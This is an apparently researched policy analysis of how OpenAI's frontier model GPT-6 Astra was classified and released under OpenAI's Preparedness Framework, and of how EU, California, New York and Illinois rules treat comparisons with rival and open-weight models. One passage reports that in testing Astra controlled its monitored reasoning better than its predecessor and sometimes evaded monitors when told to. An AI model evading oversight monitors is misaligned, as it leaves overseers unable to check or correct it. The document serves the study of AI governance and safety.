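According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused only the Astra activities that fell short of its new controls, which included isolated testing environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model's weights. It was still putting those controls in place at the time. On 18 August OpenAI confirmed that some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements and was continuing.

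OpenAI also announced that it would pause its latest models' reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. According to OpenAI, the pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. The halt to Astra work that didn't meet the new controls is therefore more direct evidence about the Critical rule.

OpenAI has a good defence. The halt requirement applies to models that have reached the Critical threshold, and in early August OpenAI had found only that it could not rule this out. For models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards during development but does not clearly require a halt. OpenAI therefore tightened its controls before it was certain it had to. By 1 September it had specified the safeguards it considered necessary, so it could argue that it no longer had a reason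 to halt.

The defence is weaker on what "specified" means. OpenAI released Astra without first publishing a general standard for Critical safeguards. Outsiders can read what OpenAI did for Astra but can't judge it against a standard written beforehand. A company that decides what is sufficient while preparing a launch can easily fit the standard to the model.

OpenAI applied the classification strictly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra attacked a widely used browser and an operating system without expert guidance. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours. But the security company Irregular, which tested Astra separately, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved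 none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

The Critical definition requires a model to find and exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI accepted the higher rating and the drawbacks that came with it, although it could have cited Irregular's results to argue against the label. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company also warned customers that safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

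### Whether the risk stayed below the threshold

OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group. The public evidence is mixed. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick it into giving harmful cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside testing companies found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. But OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with attacks, and the company added protections against them.

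OpenAI's ability to supervise Astra also fell. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the written reasoning that the company's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Other OpenAI tests suggest that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules without being told to, so these results don't show that the release was a mistake. But monitoring was one of the safeguards on which OpenAI based its decision to release the model.

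OpenAI published no estimate of the remaining risk and no figure for the most it would accept, so nobody outside the company can check Astra's risk against a threshold, as the invented case does with its 0.5 per cent figure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already argued in 2025 that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI set no level of assurance for its safeguards. OpenAI keeps the full Safeguards Report private because parts of it could help attackers. The Seoul commitments allow this, but under them OpenAI should still share more detail with trusted actors such as its home government.

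The Critical level was therefore absolute only in the sense that OpenAI could not ignore it, and reaching it caused delays and extra expense. It did not set a level of danger above which the company would not release a model. OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that its safety standards can stop a release. In November, OpenAI described a system in which a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development and deployment.

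### Whether OpenAI cited its rivals

OpenAI did not give a rival's model as a reason for releasing Astra or for accepting weaker safeguards. In its announcements on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, it justified the decisions by Astra's own capabilities and safeguards, and compared Astra only with earlier OpenAI models.

OpenAI did mention the spread of these capabilities elsewhere, but it drew other conclusions. In August its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, explained to reporters why OpenAI was tightening its practices, saying the company felt an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios. In the system card, OpenAI argues that as advanced cyber capabilities become more widely available, defenders need to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. It uses this availability argument to support giving verified security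 teams fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI did not publicly rely on a rival, but its Safety Advisory Group may still have given rivals' models some weight under section 4.2. Reviewers can't rule this out because OpenAI has not published the group's full reasoning.

### What Astra's safeguards imply for open weights

Most of the safeguards OpenAI relied on for Astra work only because it hosts the model. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of a set of tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue access. Someone who downloaded the weights and trained away the refusals might get at least as much help, without passing any identity check.

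OpenAI therefore could not use its case for releasing Astra to justify publishing the weights. On the stand-alone reading, OpenAI would need protections inside the model that survive retraining by an attacker, and current research gives no assurance that such protections exist for hacking skills. The marginal reading could still permit publication, but only after somebody else had published an equally dangerous open model. OpenAI would then have to explain why a risk that required a month of new controls in August had become tolerable without them.

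## What European and American law adds

The Seoul commitments are voluntary, so a company that interprets them loosely risks criticism but no penalty. The law has started to change that. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws for developers of the most advanced models. A company still chooses most of its own thresholds, but it has to explain them to officials, and it has less freedom to count a rival's model as part of the baseline risk.

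### What the European Code exempts

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. A company can meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter covers frameworks, testing, safeguards and reports to the Commission's AI Office. The Code is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that companies may show compliance in other ways.

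Companies that sign the Code promise in Commitment 6 to protect their models against theft, leaks and unauthorised access. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. Google's adjustment clause rests on similar reasoning.

A model that only equals a rival's is not "inferior" to it, so proving equivalence doesn't qualify a company for the exemption. The company needs a single open model that is better than its own, and it can't combine the strengths of rivals that each lead on different tests, as gpt-oss's rivals did.

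The text doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. A model might trail an open rival in coding and mathematics but lead it in virology. Companies that sign the Code agree to interpret it in light of its aim of reducing systemic risks, which favours comparing dangerous capabilities separately.

If a stronger open model exists, the exemption lets a company spend less on securing its own model's weights, but it doesn't settle whether the company may publish them. The security measures protect weights that are still private, and the duty to maintain those measures ends once the company publishes the weights.

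### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 governs the release decision, which works as follows:

1. For each danger, the company defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present level.
2. It explains how using these tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.
3. It compares the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for testing errors, later gains in capability and safeguards that people get around.
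4. If a risk is unacceptable, it holds back, restricts or withdraws the model, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
5. It sends the AI Office a report that justifies its conclusion and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The company decides what counts as acceptable. Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether the company may consider competitors' models when it decides. They read Commitment 6 as permitting comparison with open models for security risks, but find it "less clear" whether companies may do the same for safety risks. One of them, Markus Anderljung, knows the text well because he was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the chapter.

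The Code gives a company some support for taking a rival's model into account when it assesses its own. The company may define its risk tiers using risk estimates and "other suitable metrics", and may gather evidence from market analyses of what other models can do. The Code also describes the danger from weapons partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", without saying what baseline to measure from. If a rival's open model has already lowered those barriers, the company can argue that its own won't lower them much further.

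The case against is stronger. The drafters included an exemption based on open models in Commitment 6 but not in Commitment 5, which covers safety measures. Under Commitment 5, a company must use safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how it will release the model. One of the suggested measures is to withhold the weights at first. The company must also find that the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, which resembles the stand-alone reading of the Seoul text. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes the release strategy and how easily people can remove a model's guardrails, and a rival's carelessness doesn't change either of these for the company's own model.

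A company could still write the comparison into its criteria, but it would have to defend that choice in a report that the AI Office normally receives unredacted, whereas under the Seoul commitments it could keep its reasoning private.

### Reference models, and models outside the rules

The Code does allow one kind of safety comparison. A company may treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model" and then skip some work, such as finding outside evaluators and publishing a summary of its report. It must still judge the risks acceptable and apply safety measures.

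A rival's model can serve as the reference only if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or its developer has completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and reported to the AI Office.
- The company relying on it knows enough about it to carry out a full assessment itself, which includes having the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

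The new model must then score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk.

This is the opposite of an adjustment clause, because a rival's weak safeguards would be a reason to reject its model as a reference. The date condition is weak because an older open model can meet it even if no one has assessed it. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped, which is too late to reverse an open release.

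A company might instead argue that its model falls outside these rules. The Act defines systemic risk by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as rivals improve, much as it does under the Seoul commitments. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries systemic risk, and the experts urged the Commission to give companies a quick way to contest that presumption. If the Commission does so, a developer whose open model trails the frontier could cite its rivals' progress to escape the safety duties as well as the security ones, which would be a much broader exemption than the one in Commitment 6.

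### A template that copies the exemption

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) repeats the security exemption, but METR wrote it from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the Code, so it isn't evidence that any company has adopted the exemption. Real developers can copy the framework because METR released it into the public domain.

The template shows that a framework can treat security and release differently. One of its tiers covers models that could significantly improve a non-expert's chances of making a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. The hypothetical developer would not publish the weights of such a model, and METR includes no exception for cases where equivalent models are already available. To decide whether a model is in this tier, the developer compares its test scores with those of three models from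 2025, including Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent. A rival's later release could free the developer from guarding its weights closely, but it would not allow the developer to publish them, because it doesn't change those scores.

METR cautions that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers and that the template may not fully comply with it.

### California's exception for public information

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to share their assessments of catastrophic risk.

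A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model would "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. As with the "substantially contribute" test in Meta's 2026 framework, a model can contribute materially even if another model could have made the same contribution.

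The definition has an exception for information that is already public. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, the information must be available in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is an AI system trained on broad data for general use, so a textbook or website counts as a source, but a rival's chatbot or downloadable model does not. The exception is effectively an availability clause with a pre-AI baseline.

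A company may argue about three points:

- **Republished answers.** If someone posts a rival model's answers on a website, the company could claim that the website is the source. This would defeat the purpose of the wording, but the text doesn't explicitly rule it out.
- **Tailored help.** A textbook may contain the same facts as a model's answer without explaining why a particular experiment failed. The company would have to show that the two are substantially similar in form.
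- **Actions.** The exception covers information that a model outputs. It doesn't cover a cyberattack that the model carries out itself, even if a rival's model could do the same.

This matters for companies with comparative thresholds, such as Amazon and Microsoft. A model that gave no significant uplift over a rival's open model could still pose a catastrophic risk under California law.

### What a company owes if it departs from its framework

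California's law works mainly by requiring large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, implement and comply with their own frameworks (California Legislature, 2025). It doesn't set a level of risk at which a company must withhold a model. The state's Attorney General enforces the law, which, as signed, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

Suppose a company's framework has a fixed threshold for biological weapons and no availability clause. If the company publishes a model above the threshold because a rival has done so, it breaks the law even if the release adds almost no risk. If the framework has an availability clause, following that clause counts as complying with the framework. A company that wants to rely on a rival's release therefore has a legal reason to include the clause beforehand.

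A company could also amend its framework shortly before the release. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which largely follows California's law, gives a company 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. The public might then learn about a new availability clause weeks after the weights were released. But the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time of release, and a reviewer should look there for any reliance on a rival's model.

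The Illinois text also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that reported no catastrophic risk only because a rival's model offered the same help would risk violating this rule, since the definition of catastrophic risk doesn't allow that reason.

### How New York and Illinois differ

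New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the definitions of catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois as virtually identical. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate engrossed has the same public-information exception as California's law, and also does not count foundation models as sources. New York's exception probably works the same way, but a reviewer should check its exact wording.

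All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A rival's release doesn't change that threshold, so a company stays covered even if it falls behind the frontier. But a small open model can fall outside the laws however dangerous it is.

The Illinois text also defines deployment, which the Seoul commitments do not, and its definition covers open release. To deploy a model means to make it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access given mainly for research or evaluation, but a company would struggle to apply that exclusion to weights that anyone can download.

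The largest difference is the outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies SB 315 as the first American law to require one. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted documents. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, including the duty to follow the framework, and report the company's reasons for it. If a company had quietly lowered its safeguards because of a rival, the audit would be the most likely way for that to come out. But an annual audit could come months after an open release, and the auditor checks whether the company complied, not whether the release was wise.

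| Law | Can a rival's open model help the company? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, security measures | Yes, if it is more capable than the company's model | AI Office |
| EU Code, safety measures | Unclear, but the Code contains no exemption | AI Office |
| California | Not under the exception for public information | Attorney General |
| New York | Probably not, because the definition is virtually identical | State authorities |
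| Illinois | Not under the exception for public information | Attorney General, plus an independent auditor from 2028 |

### OpenAI's framework for these laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is the company's official framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI continues to use its Preparedness Framework as well.

The newer document has no adjustment clause and bars deployment above an acceptable level of residual risk. For biological and chemical weapons, it keeps the 2021 baseline, so a rival's release can't move a model into a lower tier. The cybersecurity tiers are less fixed. The lowest includes models whose help is equivalent to "publicly available resources", and the next depends partly on whether a model removes "existing bottlenecks". OpenAI could argue that rivals' open models affect what both phrases cover.

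The two documents also count different harms. Under section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI asks whether weaker safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's newer legal framework includes any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. If weaker safeguards hardly affected the chance of a mass catastrophe but left too much risk of a smaller attack, OpenAI could meet the condition in section 4.3 and still be unable to deploy the model under the legal framework.

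OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond what the law requires, but section 4.3 lets the company do less. If OpenAI used that section to release a model whose residual risk exceeded the acceptable level, it would violate the framework, which California requires it to follow. An official would find such a violation hard to prove, because OpenAI gives no figure for acceptable risk.

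### Liability when a rival has done the same

SB 315 allows only the Illinois Attorney General to seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. Victims cannot sue under SB 315, so they would have to rely on ordinary liability law. A company might then argue in its defense that the harm would have happened without its release because the attacker would have used a rival's model.

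Williams and colleagues doubt that this defence is safe. Courts often ask whether the harm would have occurred "but for" the defendant's conduct, but some legal systems drop that test when several parties contributed to the same harm, as in the asbestos example. They also argue that a company is more exposed to liability if it recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and then weakened them because a competitor had weakened its own, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

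A company that uses an adjustment clause has put on record that its model is dangerous, which gives a claimant useful evidence, whereas a company with a comparative threshold may have no such record. Liability could therefore push companies towards comparative thresholds, which are less transparent, although a company's test results would still show what it knew.

Williams and colleagues don't offer a full legal analysis, and the rules vary between jurisdictions. A victim would also have to show that the attacker used the company's model, which is difficult with open weights because the developer has no logs of its use.

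Legislators could also narrow liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Under the bill, a company could cite a rival's earlier release as evidence that its own was not reckless.

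### Enforcement so far

Regulators have had little time to act. The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules only since 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in effect. California's law has applied for almost a year, but there appears to have been no public enforcement action over an availability clause. Nobody yet knows whether a regulator would accept a rival's earlier release as justification for publishing a dangerous model.
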